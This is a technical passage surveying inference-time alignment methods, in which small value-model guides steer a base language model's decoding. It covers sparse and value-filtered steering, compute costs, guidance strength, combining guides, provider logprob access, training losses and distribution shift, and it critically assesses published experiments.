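Reweighting has little effect when the base model is nearly certain. If one token has a probability of 99%, a rival with 1% and a value 0.5 higher rises only to 7% at β = 4. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) therefore calls the guide only where the base model is uncertain, as measured by the entropy of its next-token probabilities, −Σ p ln p. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and 1.1 when three are equally likely. The best threshold was around 1.0 across the models tested. Choosing positions at random worked worse, and steering only the first tokens of an answer helped with safety but soon stopped helping with general instructions.

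In most tests, steering between 20% and 80% of tokens gave the best results, and steering more than that either didn't help or made results worse. Harmful prompts needed more intervention than ordinary ones because the base model was less certain when responding to them. With 20% to 40% of tokens steered, Qwen3 models that had only been pretrained matched their officially fine-tuned versions on most benchmarks. Llama 3 models did so only on safety, which the researchers attribute to the base models' lack of fluency.

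Steering about 20% of tokens also matched best-of-8 at roughly a quarter of the computation. This comparison somewhat favors the sparse method because the best-of-8 baseline picked its answers with the guide instead of the stronger reward model used to train it. The baseline also sampled from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, while the steered model used ten. The main judge was a reward model from the same series as the one used to train the guide, though a check with GPT-4o ranked the methods in the same order. The paper acknowledges that entropy is an imperfect signal, since the base model can confidently pick a token that sends the answer in the wrong direction.

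### Filtering out unsafe tokens

For safety, it can make sense to intervene only when the base model is likely to produce an unsafe answer. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) uses the value model to predict the chance of a safe answer, and forbids any token whose value falls below a threshold c. The remaining tokens keep their original proportions. With c = 0.7, tokens with values of 0.8 and 0.95 are treated the same, whereas exponential reweighting would shift probability towards the second.

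The threshold comes with a guarantee. Consider only the answers that would have been safe without any intervention. If the values are exact and every prompt has the same probability p of a safe answer, the share of these answers that the filter disturbs is at most

c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p.

For p = 0.9, the limit is 11% at c = 0.5 and 2.8% at c = 0.2. When p varies between prompts, the second factor becomes an average. The proof relies on each value being the average of the values one token later, so values are unlikely to fall very low on the way to a safe answer. Errors in the predicted values break the guarantee, so the researchers set the threshold using a separate collection of safe answers. The measured rate of needless intervention then stayed close to the target.

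To apply the filter, the program samples up to K tokens from the base model and keeps the first one that passes. If none passes, it keeps the one with the highest value. The guide needs almost no computation because it reuses the base model's hidden state, the internal numbers from which the model computes its output. But the hidden state for a candidate exists only after the base model has processed that candidate, so every rejected token requires another step of the base model.

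Across the safety datasets, the filtered answers stayed closer to the base model's answers than the answers from Controlled Decoding and two other methods did, with a similar or better balance of safety and helpfulness. The paper also makes the stronger claim that filtering withstands errors in the guide better than reweighting does. After the researchers added random noise to the values, the filter produced more harmless answers than Controlled Decoding in 14 of 15 settings. But they ran Controlled Decoding at a strength of 0.2. With values between 0 and 1, that setting can change the odds between two tokens by at most 22%, so it barely steered the model. The test is therefore weak evidence of how the two rules compare at a strength that someone would use for safety.

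### What guidance costs

If the base model needs m units of computation per token and the guide needs n, top-k reweighting needs roughly m + kn units for each token of the final answer. Best-of-N needs roughly N(m + n), where n is now the reward model's computation per token, and blockwise search needs roughly K(m + n). The table uses billions of parameters as the unit.

| Method | Computation per token | Relative to plain decoding |
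|---|---|---|
| 70B base, 1B guide, k = 20 | 70 + 20 = 90 | 1.3 |
| 7B base, 1B guide, k = 20 | 7 + 20 = 27 | 3.9 |
| 7B base, 7B guide, k = 20 | 7 + 140 = 147 | 21 |
| Blockwise search, 70B base, 1B guide, K = 6 | 6 × 71 = 426 | 6.1 |
| Best-of-128, 70B base, 1B reward model | 128 × 71 = 9,088 | 130 |

Which rule takes less compute depends on the size of the guide relative to the base model. Reweighting puts the extra work on the guide, so it adds little compute when the guide is small. Blockwise search puts most of the work on the base model, so it takes at least K times the compute of plain decoding even with a tiny guide. When the two models are the same size, blockwise search takes less compute, with six chunks requiring 12 times as much as plain decoding and reweighting with 20 candidates requiring 21 times as much.

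Most of Han and colleagues' results belong in the high-compute row because their main experiments used guides as large as the base model. This is consistent with their claim to use at least six times less compute than best-of-128, since 128/21 is about 6.1.

The sum leaves out several things that affect resource use, including memory. At two bytes per weight, a 1B guide adds 2 GB to the 140 GB of a 70B model, but a 7B guide doubles the memory that a 7B model needs. Both models also store intermediate results for the prefix.

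The guide also adds latency to every token, because it can run only after the base model proposes candidates, and the base model can continue only after the sampler chooses one. Best-of-128 can generate its answers in parallel on enough hardware, so the user's wait may be far shorter than the factor of 130 suggests.

Batching, or serving many requests together, can raise or lower the estimate. With a single user, fetching weights from memory usually takes longer than the arithmetic. A 1B guide with Zhou and colleagues' mask then adds only about 1.4% to the weights the processor fetches at each step, much less than the 29% in the sum. On a busy server, where one fetch serves many users, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck and the sum is more realistic. Sparse steering reduces the arithmetic further, though the guide still has to read the tokens it skipped before it can score the next ones.

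### Guidance strength and over-optimisation

A user can change β at any time without retraining, whereas PPO would need a new training run for each setting. Han and colleagues trained one guide to reward brevity and another to reward formality. As they raised β for the first, the average reply got steadily shorter. Raising it for the second changed an explanation of data compression from jokes and emojis to technical prose. K and M serve the same purpose as β in blockwise search, as does the threshold in filtering.

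The right β depends on the guide's accuracy and on the scale of the reward, since doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. A high β makes the output sensitive to the guide's largest errors. Suppose a token with a base probability of 0.1% is no better than its rivals, but the guide scores it 0.3 higher. Its probability rises to 2% at β = 10 and to 89% at β = 30. An answer of several hundred tokens leaves many chances for such an error, and when the guide scores 20 candidates at each position, it is likely to overrate at least one of them.

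Strong plain-value guidance lowered accuracy even on Zhou and colleagues' maths problems, which had checkable answers, so this failure is separate from the problem of a flawed reward. In the sparse-steering experiments, raising the guidance strength β while steering every token made two Qwen3 models worse at following general instructions. Steering fewer tokens allowed a higher β before quality fell, presumably because the value model had fewer chances to degrade the output.

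A small k also gives some protection, because it prevents scoring errors from raising the relative probability of very improbable tokens. Blockwise search limits the effect of errors more strictly, because the guide, however wrong it is, can only select among K chunks that the base model generated, and each selection adds a bounded amount of divergence.

### Combining guides

Several guides can steer the same model at once. If a reward is a weighted sum of two others, its plain value is the same weighted sum of their plain values, a × V₁ + b × V₂, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The sampler can therefore add the weighted scores of separately trained guides, and the user can choose the weights when using the model.

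Han and colleagues combined three guides for summaries, one each for accuracy to the source, coverage of the main ideas and conciseness, and all three rewards rose. PPO trained on the sum of the same rewards shifted between objectives and ended up optimizing one of them poorly. Mudgal and colleagues combined helpfulness with length. Their helpfulness guide tended to make replies longer. A negative weight on length brought replies back to normal length but also lowered the win rate for helpfulness. When rewards conflict, combining guides lets a user choose a compromise but doesn't remove the conflict.

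Plain values have an advantage here because, unlike soft values, they can be added across rewards. Suppose half of a prefix's completions are correct but rude and the other half are polite but wrong, with a reward of 1 for correctness and 1 for politeness. Every completion earns a total of 1. The two plain values are 0.5 each, so their sum is also 1. At η = 0.1, the two soft values are about 0.93 each. Their sum of 1.86 is close to the 2 that a correct and polite answer would earn, but no completion of this prefix is both. Computing the exact soft value would require a guide that had learned the two rewards jointly.

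Each added guide increases the compute needed for decoding. For a 70B base model, going from one 1B guide to three raises compute from 1.3 to 1.9 times that of plain decoding, while three 7B guides on a 7B model would raise it to 61 times.

### What the provider has to reveal

The rules need different amounts of access to the base model:

| Rule | What the base model must provide |
|---|---|
| Filtering with a value head | Hidden states, which in practice means the weights |
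| Steering at uncertain positions | All next-token probabilities, to compute the entropy exactly |
| Top-k reweighting | Probabilities of the k most likely tokens |
| Blockwise search | Text only, if the model can continue a partial answer |
| Best-of-N | Text only |

When an interface returns only the top few tokens, as in the GPT-3.5 experiment, the sampler can choose only from those. It also has to send a new request for every token, because otherwise the provider's sampler would choose the next one. Blockwise search needs fewer requests, but it doesn't work with an interface that always starts a new reply.

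Commercial interfaces usually report token probabilities as logarithms, or "logprobs", and access to them has become unreliable. A user showed in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, that OpenAI returned the 20 most likely tokens for GPT-4.1 nano. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and OpenAI has withheld their logprobs since o1-preview, according to a post in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* In January 2026, a user in the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* could still get logprobs from those two models by switching reasoning off. By March, a post in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* said that requests for logprobs were expected to return an error across the GPT-5 series.

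Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface ignores the logprobs setting, according to its 2025 documentation, and allows only one sample per request, so K chunks would take K requests. Google has provided more access to logprobs. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced them for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. The reference pages of LangChain, a library for building on language models, give a range of 1 to 20 candidates per step. But one developer reported in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* that Google's newer interface lacked the setting, and another complained in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* that access had been intermittent for almost a year.

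These notices and posts date from early 2026 at the latest, and all three companies have released newer models since, so they may not describe what the flagship models of late 2026 return. Even where logprobs are available, if the provider hides a reasoning model's working, a guide can read and steer only the final answer, after the model has made most of its decisions. Models with downloadable weights have neither problem, and every rule in the table works on them.

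## Training the guide on the large model's own samples

Developers train the guide with ordinary supervised learning. They sample answers from the base model, score them, and train the guide to predict each answer's final score from unfinished versions of it. Published methods differ in the target value they assign to each unfinished answer, the loss they minimise and the guide's output layer. In one set of maths experiments that varied these choices separately, each changed accuracy by about one to three points.

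### A training run from start to finish

The chat experiment of Han and colleagues shows the whole procedure. Their prompts came from Anthropic's Helpfulness and Harmlessness dataset, which holds about 161,000 conversations between a person and an assistant. Their base model was a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 that they had first fine-tuned on the dataset's preferred replies. Training the guide then took four steps:

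1. The base model writes replies to the prompts, at a sampling temperature of 0.7.
2. A reward model scores each finished reply.
3. A program uses that score to compute a target for every prefix of the reply.
4. An optimiser adjusts the guide to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the targets.

Sampling at a temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the tokens that were already likely. At 0.7, a token that was 50 times less likely than its rival becomes about 270 times less likely. This gives cleaner text, but the training data then contain fewer of the improbable candidates that the guide will later have to score.

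The guide in this experiment was another seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 with a linear head, a final layer that turns the network's hidden state into a single number. A transformer computes a hidden state at every position in one pass, so a 400-token reply yields 400 predictions. Han and colleagues trained the guide with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which leave the existing weight matrices fixed and learn a small correction to each as a product of two thin matrices. They used rank 32, at which the correction to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has about 262,000 trainable numbers, or 1.6% of the matrix's size. Training made one pass over the data, in batches of 32 examples.

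To guide GPT-3.5's use of a home-search tool, Han and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model on GPT-3.5's responses to 8,000 queries, with success or failure as the reward.

To check a guide, they cut replies off halfway, had the base model complete each one ten times, and compared the guide's prediction with the average reward of the ten completions. For the chat task, they trained three guides with different learning rates and kept the one with the lowest squared error on this test. Averaging ten completions makes the test much less noisy. For a prefix with a 70% chance of success, random variation in the measured reward adds 0.021 to the expected squared error with ten completions and 0.21 with one, even if the guide's prediction is perfect.

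### Copying the final reward to every prefix

The simplest target for a prefix is the reward that its own answer went on to earn. If a finished reply scores 0.8, every prefix of that reply gets the label 0.8. Yang and Klein trained their classifiers this way on yes-or-no labels, making a separate training example from each prefix. Mudgal and colleagues applied the same idea to numerical rewards, with the loss

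loss = ½ Σ (V(prefix) − r)²,

where r is the final reward and the sum runs over all prefixes of the answer.

Each label is the result of a single rollout, so it can be far from the value that the guide should learn. Take a prefix from which the base model succeeds 70% of the time. Its label is 1 in 70% of samples and 0 in the rest, and never 0.7. But if the guide predicts v, its average squared error is

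0.7 · (v − 1)² + 0.3 · v² = (v − 0.7)² + 0.21.

The error is lowest at v = 0.7, the plain value. The 0.21 is the variance of the reward, which no prediction can reduce. Single-rollout labels are noisy but unbiased, because this variance does not depend on v and so leaves the average direction of each training update unchanged.

Mudgal and colleagues prove the general case by averaging over the possible endings of each prefix, which must come from the base model. This replaces the reward in the gradient with its expected value. They also prove that training converges to the right answer, but only if the loss surface has no bad local minima, which is generally not true of large neural networks. The labels are unbiased even when that assumption fails.

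Unbiased labels help only if their noise averages out. Almost every long prefix appears just once in the training data, so the averaging has to happen across similar prefixes, which the guide must learn to treat alike. A guide that memorised its training set would predict 0 or 1 everywhere and be useless. All prefixes of an answer also share its outcome, so a 400-token answer supplies 400 labels but only one independent result.

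Several rollouts from the same prefix give a better label than one. *MAVIS* (2025), which trains guides for several rewards, samples a tree of continuations and uses the average reward below each branching point as the target. Averaging four rollouts instead of one halves the standard error of a label, but the extra completions could have been used for new prompts.

Zhou and colleagues sampled 16 answers per maths question and labelled every prefix of an answer with that answer's result. They then dropped questions whose 16 answers were all correct or all wrong, since these offer no contrast between good and bad answers. This filter biases the labels. A question that the base model solves 2% of the time passes the filter only 28% of the time, and when it does, an average of 7% of its sampled answers are correct. The guide may therefore be too optimistic about hard questions. But the filter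 multiplies the odds of success by the same factor for every prefix of a question, so it does not change which next token looks best.

### Targets built from the guide's own predictions

Another way to reduce noise is to use the guide's later predictions as part of the target for its earlier ones. This is called bootstrapping, and the standard version is temporal-difference learning, or TD(λ). For a reward that arrives only at the end, its targets follow the rule

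target(prefix) = (1 − λ) · V(next prefix) + λ · target(next prefix),

where the next prefix is one token longer, and both the value and the target of a finished answer equal its reward. At λ = 1 the rule copies the final reward to every prefix. At λ = 0 the target is simply the guide's prediction one token later, so information about the reward has to work its way back from the end of the answer over many updates. (The version of this formula in the appendix of Han and colleagues omits the guide's prediction for the current prefix, apparently by mistake.)

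Han and colleagues used λ = 0.95 for most tasks and 0.98 for the home-search tool. The effect of λ compounds over the remaining tokens, so even values this close to 1 can leave the actual reward with little weight in the target. At λ = 0.95, that weight is 38% with 20 tokens left to write and 0.6% with 100 left, when almost the whole target consists of the guide's own predictions.

Bootstrapping makes the training targets less noisy but introduces bias. Suppose that the next token after a prefix is always the same, and that the token after it determines the outcome, which is a success 70% of the time. If the guide wrongly predicts 0.9 instead of 0.7 after the next token, the targets for the current prefix are as follows:

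| λ | Average target | Standard deviation of the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0 |

More samples would average out the noise in the top row but not the error in the bottom row, which shrinks only as the guide's later predictions improve.

Mudgal and colleagues use a form of bootstrapping that they call CD-Q. Its target is the average of the guide's predictions over all possible next tokens, weighted by the base model's probabilities:

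target(prefix) = Σ base(token | prefix) · V(prefix + token).

The target is therefore the same whichever token the sampled answer contains. The training answers can come from any source, because the weights in the average already reflect the base model. However, training requires the base model's probabilities at every position, and the bias of bootstrapping remains.

When Mudgal and colleagues used reply length as the reward, a guide trained on copied rewards made much noisier predictions than a CD-Q guide. They suspect this noise is why blockwise search worked so much worse with that guide. The noise is a little surprising because they tested the predictions on finished replies, for which a copied label is exact. It probably came from training on unfinished prefixes, which make up nearly all the examples and are scored with the same weights as finished replies. On helpfulness and harmlessness,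 the two guides agreed with human preferences about equally often (63.1% for CD-Q and 62.9% for copied rewards).

Other results on bootstrapping are also mixed. Han and colleagues got a better balance of reward and KL divergence on the chat task with λ = 0.95 than with copied rewards. On summaries, lowering λ to 0 made results slightly worse. But *Length Value Model* reports that λ = 1 worked best for predicting the remaining length of an answer, a task in which every token contributes a known amount to the total. *Le Critique* (2026), which trains value functions for reinforcement learning, also sets λ to 1 and advises against lower values because of the bias they introduce. *MAVIS* avoids bootstrapping because it can make the training of deep networks unstable. Freezing the base model removes one source of instability, since the correct values never change, but the bootstrapped targets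 still change whenever the guide is updated.

Bootstrapping is most worth trying when rewards are noisy and samples are scarce. If training on copied rewards already works well, there is no strong reason to switch. A developer can use the ten-completion test to check whether bootstrapping helps.

### Cross-entropy for right-or-wrong rewards

When a reward can only be 0 or 1, predicting its average is the same as predicting the probability of success. Zhou and colleagues therefore replace the squared error with the usual loss for yes-or-no classification, called binary cross-entropy:

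loss = −r · ln p − (1 − r) · ln(1 − p),

where p is the predicted probability. For a prefix with a 70% chance of success, the average loss is lowest at p = 0.7, so single-rollout labels still lead to the right answer. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), which predicts success from a model's hidden states to decide when it should abandon an answer, proves that cross-entropy over all prefixes recovers the true values. The proof assumes unlimited data and a predictor flexible enough to represent them.

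The two losses have the same ideal solution but penalise errors differently. Suppose a guide predicts 0.01 where the true probability is 0.001, and 0.5 where it is 0.509. Both predictions are off by 0.009, so they add the same amount to the squared error. Under cross-entropy, the first error adds about 40 times as much to the loss as the second. Cross-entropy therefore suits the soft value, which depends on the relative size of small probabilities.

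Squared error also treats the rewards as if they had the same spread around every prediction. With 0/1 rewards, the standard deviation is 0.5 when the probability of success is 50% but only 0.1 when it is 1%. Cross-entropy accounts for this difference.

For rewards that can take many values, Zhou and colleagues propose a histogram. They divide the range of possible rewards into bins, and the guide predicts the probability that the reward falls into each one. The loss is −ln of the probability the guide gave to the correct bin. Their maths experiments needed only the yes-or-no version.

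### Matching the average prediction to the reward

Copied rewards have another possible weakness. Every prefix of an answer gets the same label, which may push the guide towards predicting the same number all the way through. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* found this in guides trained on copied rewards: their predictions changed during the first few tokens of a reply and then became nearly constant. The paper proposes a looser, aggregate loss,

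loss = (average of V over all prefixes − r)²,

which requires only the average prediction to match the reward and leaves individual predictions free to vary.

Guides trained with the aggregate loss steered better in the paper's tests and were more sensitive to local defects. To measure this sensitivity, the researchers inserted the phrase "Banana elephant purple" into replies and compared the guide's predictions for those words with its predictions for the rest of the reply. When the phrase appeared halfway through ordinary chat replies, the predictions of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 guide dropped by 4.8 standard deviations after aggregate training and 1.3 after training on copied rewards. At the very start of a reply, aggregate training gave the smaller drop, 2.1 compared with 5.2. It also gave larger drops for fluent but empty sentences and for repeated ones.

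However, minimising the aggregate loss does not train the guide to estimate the value of a prefix. Suppose every answer has two tokens, and the second is equally likely to make the answer succeed or fail. The correct plain value is 0.5 after the first token and then either 1 or 0. These predictions average 0.75 for a success and 0.25 for a failure, instead of 1 and 0, so the aggregate loss penalises them. Predictions of 0.5 followed by 1.5 or −0.5 fit perfectly, and so do predictions of 0 followed by 2 or 0. Both rank the second tokens correctly but double the gap between their values, which has the same effect as doubling the guidance strength.

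A related problem is that the inserted-phrase test favours guides whose predictions recover immediately after the phrase, because it compares the phrase with the rest of the reply, including the part that follows. A correct value should fall at the nonsense and stay lower, since the finished reply still contains it. The steering results are better evidence for the aggregate loss. But the training replies came from existing datasets (about two-thirds from a pool of 17 language models, the rest from a safety collection called WildGuardMix) rather than the base model. Neither loss therefore trained a guide to predict the base model's own values, and the comparison might come out differently on the base model's samples.

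*TPPO* (2026) models what each part of an answer adds while keeping the connection to expected reward. It trains the value function used in PPO and reconstructs a prefix's value from the accumulated outputs up to that point. A comparison with averages of sampled completions showed that this improved the estimates. The paper tests the method only in reinforcement learning, but the idea doesn't require the language model to change during training.

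### One output or one per vocabulary token

A guide with one output per vocabulary token takes less compute than a single-output guide, which must process each candidate, but it is much harder to train. At each position, the sampled answer contains only one next token, so only that token's output receives a target from the reward, and with Llama 2's vocabulary the other 31,999 or so outputs receive none.

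The problem is worst for rare tokens. Suppose the training set has 100,000 answers of 100 tokens each, or 10 million positions. A token that appears once in a million positions has only ten examples from which the guide must learn the 4,096 weights that produce that token's output. In the single-output design, the token is part of the input text, so every example trains the same output layer. The guide has also already learned something about the token's meaning in pretraining.

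Han and colleagues tried several versions of the larger output layer on a summarisation task, with a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 guide. Bootstrapping made the problem worse when they computed the value of a prefix as the exact average over all next tokens, because arbitrary predictions for rare tokens entered the training targets. Using only the token that appeared in the sample worked much better, probably because sampled tokens are usually common. CD-Q uses the same exact average, so poor predictions for rare tokens can distort its training targets too.

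They then tried a dueling network, which predicts one value for the prefix and a separate adjustment for each token. The adjustments start at zero, so a token that rarely appears in training keeps roughly the prefix's value and has little effect on decoding. The dueling network clearly improved the results. Training the value and the adjustments with separate objectives worked best of these variants, but still fell short of the single-output guide.

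Zhou and colleagues may have seen a smaller gap for two reasons. They did not bootstrap, so errors on rare tokens could not spread into the targets. They also initialized the larger output layer from the guide's original language-model layer, which already had distinct weights for every token. They suggest that the single-output guide does better because it uses more computation on each candidate.

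### How accuracy turns into reward

Zhou and colleagues tested their design choices on maths problems held out from the training sets. The top row shows their full method with one round of sampling, and each other row changes one thing.

| Guide | GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | MATH, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All prefixes, cross-entropy, single output | 82.3% | 67.4% |
| One prefix per answer | 80.5% | 64.5% |
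| Squared error | 81.4% | 65.4% |
| One output per vocabulary token | 81.4% | 66.4% |

Training on all prefixes mattered most, adding 1.8 points on GSM8K and 2.9 on MATH, although the paper's text describes the gain as up to 4%. The extra prefixes need no additional sampling and add no new outcomes, but they train the guide on many more of the positions where it will have to make predictions.

Each held-out set has about 750 problems, so each figure has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points. None of the smaller differences would be convincing alone, but every change lowered accuracy on both datasets. The MATH figures are about 20 points higher than the method's accuracy on the MATH test problems. Llama 3.1's training data may have included the published training problems, in which case the gains on new problems could differ.

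Han and colleagues measured the effect of the guide's accuracy more directly. They trained guides on three amounts of data and recorded each guide's squared error on the ten-completion test and the reward of the model it steered.

| Training samples | Squared error | Reward of the steered model |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.852 | 0.287 |
| 64,000 | 0.811 | 0.355 |
| 96,000 | 0.676 | 0.411 |

More data made the guide more accurate and the steered model better. Reward rose by 0.068 with the first additional 32,000 samples and by 0.056 with the next, so the benefit had not levelled off. Squared error fell less in the first step (0.041) than in the second (0.135), even though reward rose more, so the drop in error does not predict the size of the gain. Some of this may be chance, because there were only three guides and no repeated runs.

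Squared error is also likely to be only loosely related to how well a guide steers, because steering depends on the differences between candidate tokens at the same prefix, while squared error also counts mistakes that all the candidates share. Suppose two candidates have values of 0.9 and 0.8 on an easy prompt, and 0.2 and 0.1 on a hard one. A guide that predicts 0.85 for both candidates on the easy prompt and 0.15 for both on the hard one has a squared error of 0.0025, but it cannot steer between them. A guide whose predictions are all 0.2 too high has an error of 0.04, sixteen times as large, yet it steers perfectly under the plain-value rule. Comparing the guide's ranking of alternative next tokens with the results of rollouts from each would measure steering more directly, though it would need a separate set of completions for every candidate.

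## Distribution shift and the cost of fresh samples

A guide changes the text it scores next. A guide trained only on the base model's unguided answers may therefore be least accurate on the kind of text it scores in use. Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift. The usual remedy is to sample new answers with the guide switched on and train it again. In published experiments, one extra round added about one point of accuracy on maths problems and had mixed results on other tasks. For a large base model, sampling takes most of the compute in each round.

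### How guidance changes its own inputs

Small changes to token probabilities compound over an answer. If guidance raises the probability of each token in a ten-token pattern by half, the whole pattern becomes 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times as likely. A pattern found in 1 in 5,800 unguided answers will then appear in 1 in 100 guided answers. A training set of 100,000 unguided answers has only about 17 examples of this pattern, so the guide's predictions for such text may be poor.

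The KL divergences in Zhou and colleagues' maths experiments indicate the size of the shift. On MATH with Llama 3.1 8B, the divergence was 8.69, so a typical guided answer was about 5,900 times (e^8.69) as likely under the guided model as under the base model. On GSM8K with Llama 3 8B, it was only 14 times as likely.

The shift is also biased towards text that the guide overrates, because guidance favours candidates with high scores and some of those scores are too high. A test on unguided prefixes, like the ten-completion test described earlier, can miss this. A better test would be to cut guided answers short, let the base model finish each one ten times, and compare the results with the guide's predictions.

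Controlled Decoding and VAS train on unguided samples only. Han and colleagues justify this by assuming that the base model needs only a small change. That assumption is reasonable when the guidance strength β is low, but becomes less so as a user raises β, because stronger guidance moves the text further from the value model's training data.

### A second round of samples in Q♯

Zhou and colleagues borrow their remedy from DAgger, an algorithm Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011 for imitation learning, in which a program learns by copying an expert. A program trained only on a good driver's example has no data on cars drifting off the road, so it does not learn how to recover when its own small errors cause a drift. DAgger lets the program drive, has the expert say what to do in the situations that result, adds these answers to the old data and trains the program again.

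In Q♯, the first round uses ordinary samples from the base model. The second round goes as follows:

1. A program picks a random position in the answer.
2. The guided model writes the answer up to that position.
3. The program switches the guide off, and the base model writes the rest.
4. A checker marks the finished answer right or wrong, and every prefix from the switching position onwards gets that label.
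5. The program adds these examples to those from the first round and trains a new guide on all of them, starting again from the pretrained weights.

The new examples show what happens when the base model takes over from guided text. Among them, only the prefix at the switching position is entirely guided. Later prefixes in the same answer mix guided and unguided text, but their labels are still correct, and training on them requires no extra sampling. Prefixes before the switch get no label, so if the switching positions are spread evenly over the answer, half of the tokens in this round produce no new training examples.

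The version of the algorithm that Zhou and colleagues analyse mathematically adds a random token at the switch, so the guide sometimes learns about tokens it would wrongly avoid. In the practical version, the base model picks the next token, which gives some of the same protection, but only for tokens to which the base model assigns high probability. The proof shows that the guided model's average shortfall from the best possible score approaches zero over many rounds if the guide's network can represent the true reward distribution. The bound includes vocabulary size as a factor, so it gives little indication of how much two rounds should achieve.

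### Why the base model has to finish the answer

The soft value of a prefix depends on which model completes the answer, not on which model wrote the prefix. Suppose the base model succeeds from a certain prefix 30% of the time. If the base model completes the answers, the labels for that prefix average 0.3 in every round, however much the guide has improved. Because the target stays fixed, examples from different rounds can go into the same training set.

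If the guided model finished the answers instead, the average might be 0.3 in the first round, 0.6 in the second and 0.7 in the third. Pooling the rounds would then mix three different targets. Using only the latest round would avoid this, but the labels would no longer fit the soft-value formula, which already accounts for the effect of later steering.

In the earlier example of two tokens with success rates of 90% and 50%, the exact rule favours the first by 1.8 to 1. If the formula used a well-guided model's success rates instead of the base model's, both rates would be close to 100%. The two tokens would then get nearly equal scores, even though the second requires more steering later.

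### Letting the guided model write the whole answer

*Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless lets the guided model write the complete answer. Its method, Iterative Value Refinement (IVR), starts with several base-model answers to each prompt and trains a guide on copied rewards. The guided model then writes new answers, and the guide trains on their rewards. In each round the guide predicts the results of a different model, so its target changes.

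This change can help a method that uses the plain value. In the earlier two-branch tree, plain-value guidance usually went left. Guided completions raise the right branch's success rate from 5% to over 99.9% at η = 0.1, so a guide retrained on those results goes right almost every time.

However, IVR counts the reward that later steering earns but not the KL divergence it adds. With accurate predictions, it would treat the 90% and 50% tokens as nearly equal, as explained above. *MAVIS*, which also lets the guided model write whole answers, can correct this by subtracting from each reward a penalty for how much more likely the answer was under the guided model than under the base model. If the penalty's weight equals η, the labels measure the net score, and the two tokens again get odds of 1.8 to 1.

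*MAVIS* proves that repeating this procedure with exact values never makes the guided model worse. The proof covers an idealised problem in which later rewards count for less, and it does not establish how many rounds are needed. For text, we can get a rough idea by working backwards from the end. The first round can make the guide exactly right about the last token, since only the reward follows it, and each further round can extend this by one token. A 400-token answer could therefore need hundreds of rounds to reach the exact solution, although the first few might bring most of the benefit. By contrast, the base model's completions determine the exact soft value in a single round.

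*MAVIS* points out that high rewards may be too rare in the base model's samples for a guide to learn from, which is the argument for using guided completions. If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, 16 samples have a 1.6% chance of containing a success. If guidance raises the success rate to 1 in 20, that chance rises to 56%. Q♯ gets part of this benefit because a guided opening can bring the base model to a position from which it succeeds more often. But if the base model fails from almost every position, guided completions may be the only practical source of successful examples.

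### What the extra rounds have gained

All the guides in these experiments had about one billion parameters. Accuracy is measured on held-out problems, and the last two rows are average scores from a reward model.

| Test | Base model | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q♯, GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 82.3% | 83.5% | no major gain |
| Q♯, MATH | Llama 3.1 8B | 67.4% | 68.5% | no major gain |
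| IVR, summaries | Llama 3.2 3B | 4.25 | 4.3 | not tested |
| IVR, dialogue | Llama 3 8B | 2.82 | about 3.1 | 3.15 |

The second round gave Q♯ only eight or nine more correct answers out of about 750 on each dataset. It doubled the number of training answers as well as changing their source, and a guide trained on 32 unguided answers per question might have improved too. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that a second round helps, but not that it helps by correcting distribution shift.

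Liu and colleagues provide somewhat better evidence on this point. In their dialogue experiment, they varied the number of unguided answers per prompt in a single round. More answers gave better results, with a clear improvement at four but only a small one from four to five. Adding four guided answers in a second round then raised the reward by about 0.3. This suggests that the guided answers helped more than extra unguided ones would have, although a test with eight unguided answers would be more direct.

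On the summaries, by contrast, blockwise search with the one-round guide raised the reward from 3.2 to 4.25, and the second round added only 0.05. The first round therefore produced about 95% of the total gain. The summaries had at most 64 tokens and the dialogue replies at most 128, so guidance had fewer tokens over which to compound in the summaries. The tasks and base models also differed, so length may not be the cause.

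The same reward model trained the IVR guides and scored the results, so part of the improvement could come from exploiting its errors. GPT-4 preferred the full method's dialogue replies to the base model's 77.5% of the time, compared with 68.5% for VAS. But Liu and colleagues report no GPT-4 result for the one-round version, so this check does not show how much the second round contributed.

*MAVIS* used between one and four rounds, depending on the reward. A seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model took four rounds for helpfulness, three for harmlessness and two for humour. The researchers kept adding rounds until the guided model scored higher on the test prompts than the retrained models did, at a similar or lower KL divergence. The round counts are therefore a useful guide to how much fresh sampling the method needs, but the comparison favours *MAVIS* because the researchers used results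 on the test prompts to decide when to stop.

New samples also don't correct the shift that affects the reward model, whose scores may become less reliable as guidance moves the text away from the answers it was trained on. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem for language models whose weights change in training. Its method updates the language model and the reward model in turn, retraining the reward model on the language model's outputs from before and after each update. A guide trained on fresh samples with outdated rewards would learn the reward model's errors more accurately. Maths tasks avoid this problem when their answers can be checked without a reward model.

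### The break-even point between sampling and training

A simple rule gives the approximate computation for each token. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about six, because working out how to adjust the weights requires roughly twice as much computation as running the model. If the base model has M parameters and the guide has G, and training goes through the data E times, then

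sampling = 2M operations per token, and training = 6GE operations per token.

Sampling takes more computation than training when M is larger than 3EG. Zhou and colleagues train a one-billion-parameter guide for five epochs (passes through the data), so the two take equal computation when the base model has 15 billion parameters. In the first round, most of the computation therefore goes into training the guide with an eight-billion-parameter base model, and into sampling with a 70-billion-parameter one.

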